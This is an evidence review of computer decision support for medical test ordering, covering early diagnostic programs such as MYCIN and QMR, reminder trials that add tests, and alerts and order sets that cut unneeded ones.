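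The oracle model was probably a real obstacle, but removing it was not enough to make QMR spread widely. A company sold QMR from about 1990, but sales eventually faltered, and it is no longer on the market. Miller suspects that the seller did not train users adequately. When the developers offered the program at meetings of the American College of Physicians, they found that even highly capable clinicians could not use it productively after a one-hour lecture. Physicians needed to work on their own problems with an experienced user beside them, and the college's sessions took three half-days. Poor training may well explain the lost sales, but needing that much training is itself a reason for a busy physician not to start.

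### The work of a consultation

The best account of the practical obstacles is about MYCIN, a program that Shortliffe and others developed at Stanford in the 1970s. It used if-then rules to identify the likely cause of an infection and recommend an antibiotic. It prompted users for test results, such as blood counts and bacterial cultures, to choose the drug. In *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, MYCIN's developers explain why they never tried to put it into routine use, although they considered its decisions excellent.

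A physician who wanted MYCIN's advice would have had to find a free terminal, log on and answer a series of questions. Many of the answers were laboratory results already stored on other Stanford computers, which the physician would have had to retype. The developers considered connecting MYCIN to those computers but lacked the resources. When the research computer was busy, a consultation could take 30 minutes to an hour. Users also could not enter an important fact until the program prompted them for it.

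This account is strong evidence that the program would have been inconvenient, but not that physicians rejected it, because they never had the chance. The developers also admit that they stopped partly because funds were hard to get, two medical experts had left, and they were more interested in new computer science problems. INTERNIST-I was not available to ordinary physicians either. Only the programs that later went on sale really tested physicians' interest.

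By comparison, the Stanford group's next program, ONCOCIN, did enter limited use, at the Stanford cancer clinic in May 1981. It helped physicians manage cancer patients receiving chemotherapy under experimental treatment plans, and it suggested laboratory tests and X-rays as well as treatment. Physicians entered data in any order on a screen that looked like the paper form they would otherwise have filled in by hand. Entering the data took 5 to 7 minutes, and 30 minutes of training was enough. A printer at the front desk then produced a list of tests to schedule.

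ONCOCIN's progress fits the view that consultation programs failed because they added work to the physician's day. But ONCOCIN also had a narrower task than MYCIN, written treatment plans to draw on, and cancer specialists who had helped design it, so comparing the two programs can't isolate the effect of workload. Even so, the field came to accept the general point. Miller (1994), in *Medical diagnostic decision-support systems*, called it "common wisdom" that diagnostic programs do best where hospital computers have already captured the patient's data.

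### Narrow and unreliable knowledge

Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits (1987), in *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, argued instead that the programs were not good enough to rely on. In programs like MYCIN, rules that looked independent could interact in ways their author did not foresee, so adding knowledge to cover more diseases could damage what already worked. Rule-based programs had succeeded in tasks such as finding faults in telephone lines, where an occasional mistake mattered less than it does in a seriously ill patient.

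Schwartz and colleagues thought that programs like INTERNIST-I were weak because they matched the patient's findings to a stored profile of each disease. The same disease can look different in different patients, change over time, or be altered by treatment or by a second disease, and INTERNIST-I could not represent the order in which symptoms appeared. These programs also could not explain how they had reached a conclusion, which Schwartz and colleagues thought made it unreasonable for a physician to rely on them. A survey by MYCIN's developers supports the point about explanation, since physicians rated the ability to explain advice as the most important requirement. However, the survey measured only what physicians said they wanted, and MYCIN stayed out of routine care even though it could explain its reasoning.

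Medical knowledge also goes out of date. Active work on MYCIN ended in 1978, and within five years new antibiotics had changed the treatment of several common infections. Lists of the findings a disease causes change more slowly. Miller estimates that 1 to 3 percent of the known findings for a typical disease change each year. Even so, building and maintaining the Pittsburgh knowledge base took about 50 person-years.

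Berner, Webster and colleagues (1994) tested reliability more broadly in *Performance of four computer-based diagnostic systems*, comparing QMR with Iliad, Meditel and DXplain. DXplain, which researchers at Massachusetts General Hospital began developing in the mid-1980s, ranks possible diseases and suggests clinical or laboratory findings that would support or exclude the leading ones. Hospitals and medical schools can still subscribe to it. For the comparison, ten expert clinicians wrote summaries of 105 difficult cases involving real patients, and Berner's team entered them into each program.

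The programs' proportion of correct diagnoses ranged from 52 to 71 percent, and no program was best on every measure. On average, only 19 to 37 percent of a program's suggested diagnoses were relevant, and the programs left out more than half of the diagnoses the experts thought reasonable. But each program suggested about two relevant diagnoses per case that the experts had not considered. Berner and colleagues concluded that the programs were suitable for physicians who could pick out the relevant suggestions and ignore the rest. The study assessed only the programs' diagnoses, so it doesn't show how good their suggestions for further tests were.

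The programs' results also depended on who used them. In a later study, two physicians each used QMR on the same 154 patients, all referred with an undiagnosed illness. One obtained the correct diagnosis in 40 percent of cases and the other in 36 percent.

How much a program adds to a physician's own judgement matters most in deciding whether to use it. Friedman and colleagues (1999) asked 216 faculty members, senior residents and final-year medical students to diagnose cases before and after consulting QMR or Iliad. Their lists of possible diagnoses included the correct one in 39.5 percent of cases before the consultation and 45.4 percent afterwards. The gain is about one extra case in every 17, and some of it may reflect a second look at the case. If each consultation took ten minutes, a physician would need nearly three hours to add the correct diagnosis to the list in one more case. The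 consultations could be worth the time for a few very puzzling patients, but they add too little for everyday use.

Diagnostic programs might be more useful if they gave quicker access to a list of possible diagnoses. Feldman and colleagues found that seeing a program's ranked list significantly improved first-year residents' own lists of possible diagnoses and their management plans. The residents took an average of 15.4 minutes to complete three cases.

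### Felt need and liability

Physicians must also believe that they need help before they will look for it. MYCIN's developers had data showing that doctors often used antibiotics badly, but they thought that most physicians were satisfied with their own choices. They had not measured this, but it is plausible, because a consultation program depends on the physician to recognise a difficult case, and a confident physician who is wrong has no reason to open it. Primary care clinicians report being unsure at times which tests to order, so some demand for advice exists. Most of that uncertainty probably concerns ordinary patients, whose cases would not justify an hour's consultation.

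The evidence that fear of legal liability kept the programs out of practice is much weaker. Their developers did consider liability, and Miller co-wrote an article on the legal issues in 1985. But Miller does not blame it for QMR's decline in his history of the program, and MYCIN's developers do not list it among their reasons for stopping. Hospitals may still have worried about liability, but little evidence suggests that it was decisive.

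*Assessing the Performance of a New Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Support Tool* (2021) found that diagnostic support programs were still not in routine use. It listed practitioners' negative attitudes and the programs' poor accuracy among the proposed reasons.

### Did QMR change the tests that doctors ordered?

In a small study of QMR, researchers did ask doctors about tests. Over eight weeks, they offered consultations to doctors training in internal medicine at a university and compared the doctors' views of 31 cases before and after. The consultation added a diagnosis to the doctor's list in 14 cases and ruled one out in 8. The doctors said they would order an additional laboratory test in 10 cases, change the sequence of planned tests in 2, and drop a test in 1. They rated the consultation helpful for managing the patient in 81 percent of cases.

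These answers suggest that QMR led to more testing overall, which makes sense for a program that gives doctors more diseases to consider. But the study recorded what the doctors said they would do, had no comparison group, and did not show whether the extra tests were useful.

Bankowitz, Lave and McNeil (1992), in *A Method for Assessing the Impact of a Computer-Based Decision Support System*, described a much stronger test of the opposite hypothesis, that QMR would make diagnosis more efficient and so reduce laboratory use and cost. Their randomised trial, already under way at the University of Pittsburgh, was designed to measure the number and types of tests ordered, length of hospital stay and total charges. The researchers also planned to record how uncertain the admitting doctors were about each diagnosis, to see whether greater uncertainty led to more testing.

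It is unclear whether the trial was ever completed. No published results have been found. Miller's 2010 list of the project's publications includes none, but it also omits the 1992 description of the trial, so it could have missed a later report. Without results, the trainees' stated intentions remain the most direct evidence of QMR's effect on test ordering.

### Simpler programs that did spread

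By the 1990s, articles about diagnostic software often began with the admission that no program was in widespread use, despite years of research and millions of dollars. In a 1994 review, Miller agreed that this was true of any single program but called it misleading about the field, because diagnostic systems, most of them simple, had become "ubiquitous". They included programs that interpret electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). Schwartz and colleagues had already noted similar successes in interpreting lung function tests and electrophoresis, a laboratory method for separating proteins.

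Miller's reply is persuasive about diagnostic software in general, and it fits the evidence on data entry, because an electrocardiogram program receives its data directly from the recording. But such programs interpret a test after someone has ordered it, whereas INTERNIST-I and QMR were meant to help clinicians decide which test to do next. Test recommendations entered everyday care through reminders built into the patient's record, which could identify an overdue test without the clinician having to enter the case.

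## Do clinicians order the tests that reminders recommend?

Clinicians order more of the recommended tests when a reminder appears, though usually only a few more. In two well-known trials from Indiana, doctors followed the software's advice about twice as often when they could see it, but the typical gain across all reviewed trials is about 4 percentage points. Much of the variation between trials seems to depend on who receives the reminder and how many recommended tests clinicians were missing beforehand.

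The share of recommendations that clinicians follow does not by itself measure a reminder's effect, because they would have ordered some of the tests anyway. If clinicians follow 60 percent of a program's recommendations but would order 57 percent of the same tests without it, the reminders account for only 3 percentage points. Trials therefore need a comparison group of clinicians who don't receive the advice. The trials below mostly concern advice to add a test, since advice to drop one has had different results.

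### Forgetting or not knowing

Clement McDonald, a physician at the Regenstrief Institute in Indiana, ran the trial that later researchers treat as the start of the field. The trial, reported in *Protocol-based computer reminders* (McDonald, 1976), tested 390 rules in a clinic's computerised record system. The rules suggested checking a symptom or physical finding, ordering a test, or changing treatment. For example, if a patient was taking a diuretic, which makes the body shed water and can lower its potassium, the software prompted the doctor to check the patient's potassium level. The reminders appeared on paper, including on the form the doctor used during the visit.

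One group of trainee doctors received the reminders for about two months while another group worked without them, and then the groups swapped. The doctors acted on 51 percent of the events with reminders and 22 percent without them. In *Postscript on the Non-Perfectibility of Man*, a 1999 commentary on the trial, Tang notes that the response roughly doubled for all three types of suggestion and at every level of training.

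McDonald concluded that doctors omitted these actions mostly because they had too much to keep track of, not because they lacked knowledge. If ignorance were the main cause, reminders should have helped the less experienced doctors more. In *Physician response to computer reminders*, McDonald, Wilson and McCabe (1980) tested the idea more directly by adding references to the medical literature to some reminders. Reminders again led doctors to order more tests and change more treatments, but the references made no significant difference. The doctors did not read the cited articles, although the researchers kept copies nearby. This is only moderate evidence against ignorance as the main cause, because doctors could not learn from articles they did not read.

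Clinicians do have a lot to remember. Steele, Eisert and colleagues (2005), in *The Effect of Automated Alerts on Provider Ordering Behavior*, cite an estimate that the 40 most prescribed drugs have an average of seven interactions each with laboratory values, or about 280 in total. They also report that compliance was below 5 percent after the US Food and Drug Administration issued four warnings recommending monthly liver tests for patients on troglitazone, a diabetes drug. But overload cannot be the whole explanation, since the doctors McDonald studied took no action on about half of the events even when they were given a reminder.

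Overhage and colleagues, also in Indiana, later moved the advice from paper to the screen where doctors wrote their orders. *A randomized trial of "corollary orders" to prevent errors of omission* (1997) reports their trial on the general medicine ward of a public teaching hospital. When a doctor ordered one of 87 selected tests or treatments, the software suggested the follow-on orders needed to detect or limit its side effects, and the doctor could accept or reject each one. Over six months, 48 doctors received the suggestions and 41 did not.

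The doctors who received suggestions placed the follow-on orders 46.3 percent of the time, compared with 21.9 percent for the others. That is about one extra order for every four suggestions. Pharmacists intervened a third less often with the doctors who received suggestions, which suggests that the software was catching real omissions. The doctors readily accepted some suggestions and rejected others. The figures cover treatments as well as tests, so they do not show how well the advice worked for tests alone.

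### Alerts for patients starting a new drug

Some drugs can damage the liver or kidneys or disturb the salts in the blood, so guidelines recommend blood tests when a patient starts taking them. Several research groups built alerts for these tests in the 2000s. The alerts gave similar advice but had different results, and these differences offer some clues about how to design them.

In *Evaluation of Laboratory Monitoring Alerts Within a Computerized Physician Order Entry System*, Palen and colleagues (2006) randomly assigned 207 primary care physicians at Kaiser Permanente in Colorado to one of two versions of the prescribing screen. For 104 of them, the screen listed the recommended tests for each study drug, just below the instructions for using the drug. The physicians did not have to respond to this message. Each had been trained individually and had shown that they could find the message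 and understood how to use it.

Over a year, the physicians wrote 34,242 prescriptions for the study drugs. Patients had the recommended tests 56.6 percent of the time if their physician saw the messages and 57.1 percent if not. Palen and colleagues suggest that the text may have been too unobtrusive to change a habit. They add that physicians in the comparison group may have been reminded in other ways, such as by the pharmacist assigned to each clinic.

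Another possible reason is that the message appeared every time a physician prescribed the drug, even if the patient had already had the tests. More than half of the patients had the tests without any message, so physicians may well have learned that the message was seldom useful.

Lo, Matheny and Seger (2009), in *Impact of non-interruptive medication laboratory monitoring alerts in ambulatory care*, also found that alerts requiring no response did not increase testing in a trial of 366 clinicians at 22 clinics. The presentation *Impact of Non-Interruptive Alerts* left open whether such alerts fail because of poor screen design or because they do not interrupt. It also described the dilemma for designers, who want to minimize interruptions so that clinicians heed the most serious warnings.

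In a 2005 trial at a large health plan, Marsha Raebel and colleagues sent the alerts to pharmacists instead. *Computerized alerts and professional collaboration improve laboratory monitoring of outpatients*, a summary by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, describes the trial. The software compared drug records with laboratory records and alerted pharmacists when a patient starting one of 15 drugs had no result on file. The pharmacists ordered the missing tests themselves, reminded patients to have them, checked that they did, and dealt with abnormal results.

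Patients had the recommended tests for nearly 80 percent of new prescriptions, compared with 70 percent under usual care. Monitoring rose more for amiodarone, the heart drug in the Boston thyroid reminder, from 51 to 79 percent. The trial tested the alert and the pharmacists' work together, so it cannot show how much the alert alone would have increased testing.

A trial with several comparison groups comes closer to separating the two. *LabAlert*, a trial registration from Kaiser Permanente, describes such a trial in 15 primary care clinics. The researchers enrolled only patients who had started a study drug and had not had the recommended tests five days later. Depending on the clinic, the software put a reminder in the clinician's electronic in-basket, an automated telephone call reminded the patient, or a pharmacy team followed up. A fourth group received usual care.

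After 25 days, 22.4 percent of patients under usual care had completed all the recommended tests. The figure was 48.5 percent with the reminder to the clinician, 66.3 percent with the call to the patient and 82.0 percent with the pharmacy team. These gaps are large, but each group contained only about four clinics, so differences between the clinics could have affected the results.

| Trial | Who received the message | Without it | With it | Share of omissions removed |
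|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overhage and colleagues | Doctor writing an order | 21.9% | 46.3% | 31% |
| Palen and colleagues | Physician writing a prescription | 57.1% | 56.6% | None |
| Raebel and colleagues | Pharmacist | 70% | Nearly 80% | About 33% |
| LabAlert | Clinician, through the in-basket | 22.4% | 48.5% | 34% |
| LabAlert | Patient, by telephone | 22.4% | 66.3% | 57% |
| LabAlert | Pharmacy team | 22.4% | 82.0% | 77% |

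The last column divides the gain by the share of tests that were missing under usual care. Raebel's gain of about 10 points is much smaller than the 26 points from the in-basket reminder, but each removed about a third of the omissions. The Indiana figures count orders, whereas the other trials count completed tests, so a patient who never went to the laboratory for an ordered test would count as a failure only in those other trials.

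The LabAlert results suggest that an alert can be effective without interrupting the clinician. The in-basket message let clinicians carry on working, but unlike the text on Palen's prescribing screen, it appeared only when a test was missing. The telephone calls did better than the reminders to clinicians, perhaps because patients forget too. In *Factors Associated with Ordering and Completion of Laboratory Monitoring Tests*, Fischer (2011) interviewed patients who had missed tests their clinicians had ordered, and found that forgetting was the most common reason. But a call can help only if someone has ordered the test, and the registration does not specify who placed the orders for each group.

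### What the pooled figures measure

Roshanov, You and colleagues (2011), in *Can computerized clinical decision support systems improve practitioners' diagnostic test ordering behavior?*, reviewed randomised trials published up to January 2010. Of the 33 systems with usable results, 18 improved testing, meaning that they produced a statistically significant improvement in at least half of the testing outcomes the reviewers considered. The reviewers gave priority to the outcomes that each trial's researchers had named as most important.

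| Purpose of the test | Example | Systems that improved testing |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Bone density scan after a fracture | 5 of 6 |
| Monitoring a treatment | Liver enzymes for a patient on a statin | 5 of 8 |
| Monitoring a disease | Long-term blood sugar in diabetes | 6 of 17 |
| Other or mixed | Avoiding repeat laboratory tests | 3 of 3 |

One system appears under two purposes, so the rows add up to 19 of 34. Four of the 18 successful systems were designed to reduce testing. Without those four, 14 of 29 systems succeeded, or just under half.

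The contrast between diagnosis and disease monitoring is suggestive but rests on few trials. If systems for both purposes were equally likely to succeed, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about 7 percent of the time (Fisher's exact test). The systems also differed in other ways, such as that many of those for chronic disease gave advice about treatment as well as tests, which may have left clinicians with less attention for each recommendation.

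Counting successful trials is a poor way to measure how much a reminder helps, because statistical significance depends on the size of the trial as well as the size of the effect. If a reminder raised testing from 50 to 60 percent in a trial with 100 patients in each group, the result would not be statistically significant, and the trial would count as a failure. With 5,000 patients in each group, a rise from 50 to 52.5 percent would count as a success.

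In Palen's trial, patients prescribed statins had the recommended tests 75.7 percent of the time with reminder messages and 73.9 percent without them. For methotrexate, a drug that suppresses the immune system, the figures were 42.9 and 0 percent, but they came from only 16 prescriptions. Both differences were at or near the usual threshold for significance, although the second was more than 20 times as large. The researchers also compared many drugs separately, so they could expect one or two apparently significant results by chance.

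The Roshanov count may underestimate how often reminders help. Only 13 of the 35 trials in the review had testing as a primary outcome, and the others may have been too small to detect a change in it. Another problem is contamination, which Haynes and Wilczynski (2010) explain in their plan for the review, *Effects of computerized clinical decision support systems on practitioner performance*. A clinician who receives advice for some patients but not others may start ordering the test for everyone. The comparison group then improves too, and the advice appears less effective than it is.

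Other biases can make the evidence for reminders look stronger than it is. In 29 of the 35 trials, at least one author had helped develop the system, and Roshanov and colleagues believe that developers publish some disappointing results selectively or not at all. Statistical analysis can also overstate the evidence if it treats patients who share a doctor as independent, because one doctor's habit of ordering a test can account for many tested patients.

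The evidence is mixed on how much it matters whether a trial adjusts for patients sharing doctors. Fischer reviewed eight studies of drug-monitoring alerts, and five found small but significant improvements. The studies that found no improvement were more likely to have adjusted for shared doctors and other differences between the groups. But Roshanov and colleagues found no significant difference in success rates between trials that adjusted for shared doctors and trials that didn't. Their review is stronger evidence on this point because it includes more trials, though those trials cover many kinds of advice.

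The median gain is a better summary. A 2010 review by Shojania and colleagues, cited by Roshanov's team, found that reminders increased adherence to test recommendations by a median of 3.8 percentage points. If clinicians would have ordered 50 of 100 recommended tests without a reminder, a gain of this size would mean they ordered about 54 with one. The middle half of the gains spanned 15.9 points, so the median is a poor guide to what any particular reminder will do.

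Other reviews use different measures. *Effectiveness of electronic point-of-care reminders versus monthly feedback to improve adherence* cites Shojania's median gain of 4.2 points for reminders of all kinds and an odds ratio of 1.79 from a review by Holt and colleagues. The odds are the number of times clinicians follow a recommendation divided by the number of times they do not. An odds ratio of 1.79 would raise adherence from 50 percent to 64 percent, a gain of 14 points, but would add only about 4 points if adherence started at 90 percent. Holt's result is more favourable than Shojania's, but the gap is smaller than it first appears.

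Kwan and colleagues (2020) published a later estimate in the *BMJ*, based on 108 studies of all kinds of decision support. On average, the software increased the share of patients who received the recommended care by 5.8 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 4.0 to 7.6). That care included prescribing and vaccination as well as tests. The estimate is close enough to Shojania's figures to suggest that a gain of a few points is typical and that the Indiana trials were unusually successful.

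### Which features predict adherence

Reminders can increase testing only if clinicians are leaving out recommended tests. In *A randomized trial of electronic clinical reminders to improve medication laboratory monitoring*, Matheny, Sequist and colleagues (2008) found no benefit from reminders in clinics that already had high rates of monitoring, and recommended running future trials where rates were lower. Kwan and colleagues likewise found larger gains where fewer patients had been receiving the recommended care. If clinicians already order a test for 90 percent of the patients who need it, a reminder can add at most 10 percentage points.

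Messages also seem to work better when they go to someone with the time and authority to act on them. In Raebel's trial, the pharmacists could order the tests themselves, and following up missing results was part of their job. Palen's physicians could order the tests too, but they saw the message while doing something else. Comparing the two trials cannot show whether the recipient made the difference, because the pharmacists' alerts also identified patients with missing results and the physicians' messages did not. LabAlert is better evidence because it compared several approaches to the same kind of omission, and the pharmacy team's was the most effective.

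The value of interrupting clinicians is less certain. Palen and colleagues modelled their messages on alerts that had worked well in an earlier study, where they interrupted pharmacy staff filling prescriptions. In a survey they cite, clinicians preferred messages that did not interrupt them, but acknowledged that these would probably be less effective. However, the LabAlert in-basket reminder worked without interrupting, and frequent interruptions may add to alert fatigue.

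Clinicians' impressions are a poor guide to whether a reminder changes what they order. In one trial of reminders for HIV testing, 78 percent of users thought the software had affected the tests they ordered, but the trial found no effect on testing rates.

In Fischer's study of a large group practice, clinicians were more likely to order monitoring tests for drugs that they prescribed often and for drugs that carried the regulator's strongest safety warning. Reminders may therefore be most useful for less familiar drugs that have real risks but less prominent warnings. Fischer did not test such reminders, and a clinician who rarely prescribes a drug may also need an explanation of why the test matters.

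Most trials provide little help in choosing between reminder designs. Roshanov and colleagues found that researchers seldom described the user interface in detail, and concluded that the reasons for success and failure remained unclear. A trial that compares a reminder with no reminder can show whether that version works, but designers need trials that compare versions with each other. McDonald's test of literature references is a rare early example of such a trial.

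### From a few hospitals to ordinary practice

Most of these trials took place before decision support was common. Palen and colleagues reported in 2006 that only about 10 percent of American hospitals and fewer than 12 percent of physician practices had fully installed computerised drug ordering. Many of the early trials came from organisations that had built their own software and had researchers to refine it. Six of the eight studies in Fischer's review came from two large health systems.

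In 2009, the US Congress passed the Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health Act, which offered payments to hospitals and clinicians that adopted electronic records and met a set of requirements known as Meaningful Use. *Electronic Health Record–Based Strategy to Promote Medication Adherence Among Patients With Diabetes* credits the law and these requirements with a large increase in the use of electronic records nationwide.

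The second stage of Meaningful Use also promoted decision support directly by requiring it for high-priority health conditions, according to Lau, Overby and colleagues in *The association between use of a clinical decision support tool and adherence*. They considered the evidence of its effects mixed and the best way to deliver the advice unknown.

Wider use has produced more studies, but many of them are weak. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a more recent review, includes 69 studies, 25 of them on alerts that link drugs with laboratory tests or results. Only 13 of the 69 were randomised trials, and only 2 of those concealed group assignments from the people enrolling participants. The other 56 compared results before and after a hospital or clinic introduced alerts. A new guideline or training campaign introduced at the same time could account for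 some of the improvement in such a study, much as Palen and colleagues suspected that a cholesterol campaign had contributed to their result for statins.

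## Can decision support cut unneeded tests and scans?

Alerts can stop many of the orders that trigger them, but total testing usually falls much less, because most unneeded orders never trigger an alert. In general practice, order sets based on guidelines have cut blood tests more broadly. In a large randomised trial, decision support for expensive scans slightly reduced poorly rated orders but did not clearly change the total number of scans.

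Advice to drop a test reaches a clinician who has just chosen it and may have had reasons, while a reminder to add one mainly helps clinicians who have forgotten it. *Clinical decision support improves the appropriateness of laboratory test ordering* (Delvaux, Piessens and colleagues, 2020) lists fear of liability, the perceived expectations of patients and not knowing when a test is useful among the causes of unneeded testing. Decision support can supply missing knowledge, but it does little to reduce clinicians' fear of being sued.

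Ordering fewer tests does not necessarily improve testing, because tests can also be underused. *Laboratory test ordering in inpatient hospitals* (Zare, Meidani and colleagues, 2021) cites a meta-analysis that put overuse of laboratory tests at almost 20 percent and underuse at 45 percent.

### Repeat tests in hospital

Repeated tests are the easiest to cut, because the software can find the earlier result in the record. *A randomized trial of a computer-based intervention* (Bates, Kuperman and colleagues, 1999) covered all inpatients at a large Boston teaching hospital for 15 weeks. If a doctor reordered a test before its minimum interval had passed, a reminder showed the recent result or a notice that it was still pending. For patients in the comparison group, the software detected such orders but displayed nothing.

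Doctors cancelled 300 of the 437 orders (69 percent) that triggered a reminder, but many of those tests would not have gone ahead anyway. In the comparison group, only 51 percent of the redundant orders led to a test, compared with 27 percent in the reminder group. The reminders therefore prevented about 105 tests, roughly a third of the number cancelled.

The effect on total testing was smaller still. Zare and colleagues report 4.24 of the targeted tests per admission in the reminder group and 4.28 in the comparison group, down from 4.84 in the four months before the trial. Testing fell almost as much in the comparison group, so without that group the hospital might have credited the reminders with the whole 12 percent reduction. Some doctors may have treated patients in both groups, and this contamination may hide part of the benefit.

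Bates and colleagues estimated that the reminders would save only $35,000 a year in laboratory charges. Only 44 percent of the redundant tests performed had a computer order, the software checked only half of those orders, and doctors overrode almost a third of the reminders. If these shares are independent, reminders could have led doctors to cancel only about 15 of every 100 redundant tests. Persuading doctors to accept every reminder would have raised that number to 22, so the larger problem was the tests that the software never checked.

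A trial at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) tested an even more effective alert with a similarly narrow target. Sarkisian, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Point of care randomization (POCR) engine*, used the alert to discourage clinicians from repeating an HbA1c test within 30 days. HbA1c reflects a patient's average blood sugar over roughly the past three months, so it seldom changes much in a single month. The alert displayed the last result and removed the new order unless the clinician chose to keep it. Clinicians then signed orders for 10 percent of patients in the alert group and 65 percent in the comparison group.

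That is a very large effect for decision support, and the comparison group makes it credible. The alert's design probably helped, since a busy clinician could comply by doing nothing. But only 333 patients met the conditions in three months, at three hospitals with about 1,000 beds in total. If clinicians had signed orders for 65 percent of the alert group too, they would have ordered about 93 more tests.

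A fixed interval is also the same for stable and deteriorating patients. SmartAlert, a program developed at Stanford University, uses machine learning to predict whether a patient's next result will be stable, and discourages repeat testing if it will. Liang, Amrollahi and colleagues (*SmartAlert*, 2025) tested it on the complete blood count, which measures red cells, white cells and platelets. Their randomised pilot covered 9,270 admissions to eight units at two hospitals between August 2024 and March 2025.

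In the 52 hours after the alert, patients had an average of 1.54 blood counts, versus 1.82 in the comparison group. That is a 15 percent reduction, or one fewer test for every three or four alerts. The researchers found no adverse effect on their safety measures. The relative reduction is much smaller than at UCLA, but hospitals repeat blood counts far more often than HbA1c tests, so the alert could prevent more tests in total.

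A model that predicts a test's result comes closer to estimating the test's usefulness than one that predicts whether clinicians would order it, because a result that a clinician could have foreseen is less likely to change treatment. Predictability is still an imperfect guide to usefulness. A surgeon may need a current blood count before an operation even if it will probably be normal, while a result that fluctuates may require no action. Predicting test results to guide ordering predates machine learning of this kind. In a 1988 trial in Indiana, William Tierney and colleagues showed doctors the calculated probability that a test would be abnormal as they ordered it, and charges for the tests fell modestly.

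Many other reports compare testing before and after a hospital introduced an alert. Inpatient magnesium tests fell by about 18 percent after one such project began in March 2025, and remained at the lower level in January 2026, according to the laboratory magazine CAP TODAY. Orders created by the laboratory rose slightly. Dr Jackups, who described the project to the magazine, suspected that some clinicians had cancelled the magnesium test without realising it and then phoned the laboratory to add it. Massachusetts General Hospital used an interruptive alert to save scarce laboratory staff time. Carpenter (2025) reports that the alert reduced blood counts with a differential, which counts each type of white cell, by 32 percent. Manual differentials, which require highly trained staff, fell by 22 percent.

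A simple before-and-after comparison can also hide a benefit. Zare and colleagues describe a French hospital that introduced an alert against repeating hepatitis B and other viral tests within 90 days. Clinicians repeated 15.5 percent of the tests unnecessarily before the alert and 15.8 percent afterwards. But for one of the main tests, the share of unnecessary repeats had been rising by 0.4 percentage points a month, and the rise stopped when the alert began.

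### Order forms in general practice

An order set can influence every test on a form, whereas an alert against repeats affects only tests reordered too soon. *Assessment of decision support for blood test ordering in primary care* (van Wijk, van der Lei and colleagues, 2001) compared two electronic order forms among 60 general practitioners in 44 practices around Delft in the Netherlands. One form initially showed a shortened list of tests, and the other suggested tests based on the guidelines of the Dutch College of General Practitioners. Doctors ordered an average of 6.9 tests per form with the short list and 5.5 with the guideline version, or 20 percent fewer.

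The trial had no group using an ordinary form, and shortening a list can reduce testing by itself. *The effectiveness of interventions to improve laboratory requesting patterns* (Cadogan, Browne and colleagues, 2015) describes an earlier Dutch study in which a shorter form led doctors to order 18 percent fewer tests than colleagues using the standard one. An organisation in Israel cut its check-box form from 51 tests to 26, and orders for the deleted tests were 27 percent lower after one year and 19 percent lower after two. The guideline form would therefore probably have shown a larger advantage over an ordinary form than over the short list. However, the number of tests per form does not measure whether doctors dropped the right ones.

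Displaying prices is another way to discourage orders without blocking them, but the results are less consistent. In *The effect on test ordering of informing physicians of the charges* (1990), 121 physicians at an academic primary care practice ordered tests by computer, and half saw the charge for each test and the patient's total for the day. Those who saw the charges ordered fewer tests, but the effect did not last after the display ended. A hospital trial, *Does the computerized display of charges affect inpatient ancillary test utilization?*, found no statistically significant effect on laboratory tests or scans.

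The strongest evidence on order sets comes from ELMO, a randomised trial in Belgium. It began in December 2017 with 280 general practitioners in 72 practices. The researchers randomised whole practices so that doctors who worked together would use the same system. Over seven months, 272 of the doctors enrolled 9,683 patients and ordered 280,804 tests.

Every doctor started an order by recording one or more reasons for testing, such as diabetes, fatigue or a general check-up. The trial covered 17 reasons. Doctors in the order-set group then saw the tests that Flemish guidelines recommended for those reasons, and could accept the list, delete tests or add others. *Electronic Laboratory Medicine ordering with evidence-based Order sets in primary care* (Delvaux, De Sutter and colleagues, 2017), the plan for the trial, describes this as a nudge because the software did not restrict what doctors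 could order.

The main outcome was the share of tests that were appropriate, meaning that they agreed with the guideline for the recorded reason:

appropriate tests ordered ÷ (appropriate tests ordered + inappropriate tests ordered + recommended tests left out)

The researchers counted omissions only for diabetes, chronic kidney disease, rheumatoid arthritis and thyroid disease. The share of appropriate tests was 58 percent with order sets and 38 percent without them. The estimated difference, calculated before rounding, was 21 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 16 to 26).

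| Reason for testing | Appropriate without order sets | Appropriate with order sets |
|---|---|---|
| General check-up | 17% | 26% |
| Type 2 diabetes | 38% | 51% |
| Fatigue | 67% | 81% |
| Rheumatoid arthritis | 61% | 79% |
| Acute diarrhoea | 33% | 54% |
| Sexually transmitted infections | 33% | 29% |
| Suspected acute coronary syndrome | 4% | 6% |
| All 17 reasons | 38% | 58% |

The decrease for sexually transmitted infections could easily have been due to chance. For acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, the order set recommended sending the patient to emergency care instead of testing in the practice. The very low figures suggest that doctors who ordered tests anyway were mostly checking risk factors for heart disease.

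The 21-point difference probably overstates how much the order sets improved the choice of tests. The definition of an appropriate test matched the software's suggestions, so the outcome partly measures adherence to the software. Recording more reasons for testing also makes more tests count as appropriate, and doctors in the order-set group recorded about 2.1 reasons per order, compared with 1.5 in the other group. Patients in the order-set group were four years older on average and more likely to have a chronic disease, which could explain some of the extra reasons. But their doctors also had more incentive to record every reason, because each one brought up suggestions.

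The overall difference was larger than the difference for 16 of the 17 reasons taken separately, which could happen if the two groups recorded different reasons. When Delvaux and colleagues left out orders for general check-ups, where they thought recording was most likely to differ, the difference fell to 13 points, a more cautious estimate but still a substantial improvement.

Doctors ordered an average of 24 tests at a time with order sets and 31 without, a reduction of 23 percent, and this count does not depend on how they recorded their reasons. The true effect may be larger, since the order-set group had older and sicker patients, who usually need more tests. Recommended tests that doctors left out made up about 1 percent of the inappropriate tests in the order-set group and 0.2 percent in the other group. The order sets therefore did little to correct undertesting, at least in the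 four conditions where the researchers looked for it.

Belgium also had more testing to cut than most European countries. Delvaux and colleagues report that its use of laboratory tests per person is among the highest in Europe. Even with order sets, the Belgian doctors requested more than four times as many tests per order as the Dutch doctors who used the guideline form in van Wijk's trial. However, the trials were more than 20 years apart and may have counted tests differently. Decision support would probably reduce testing less in a country where doctors already order few tests.

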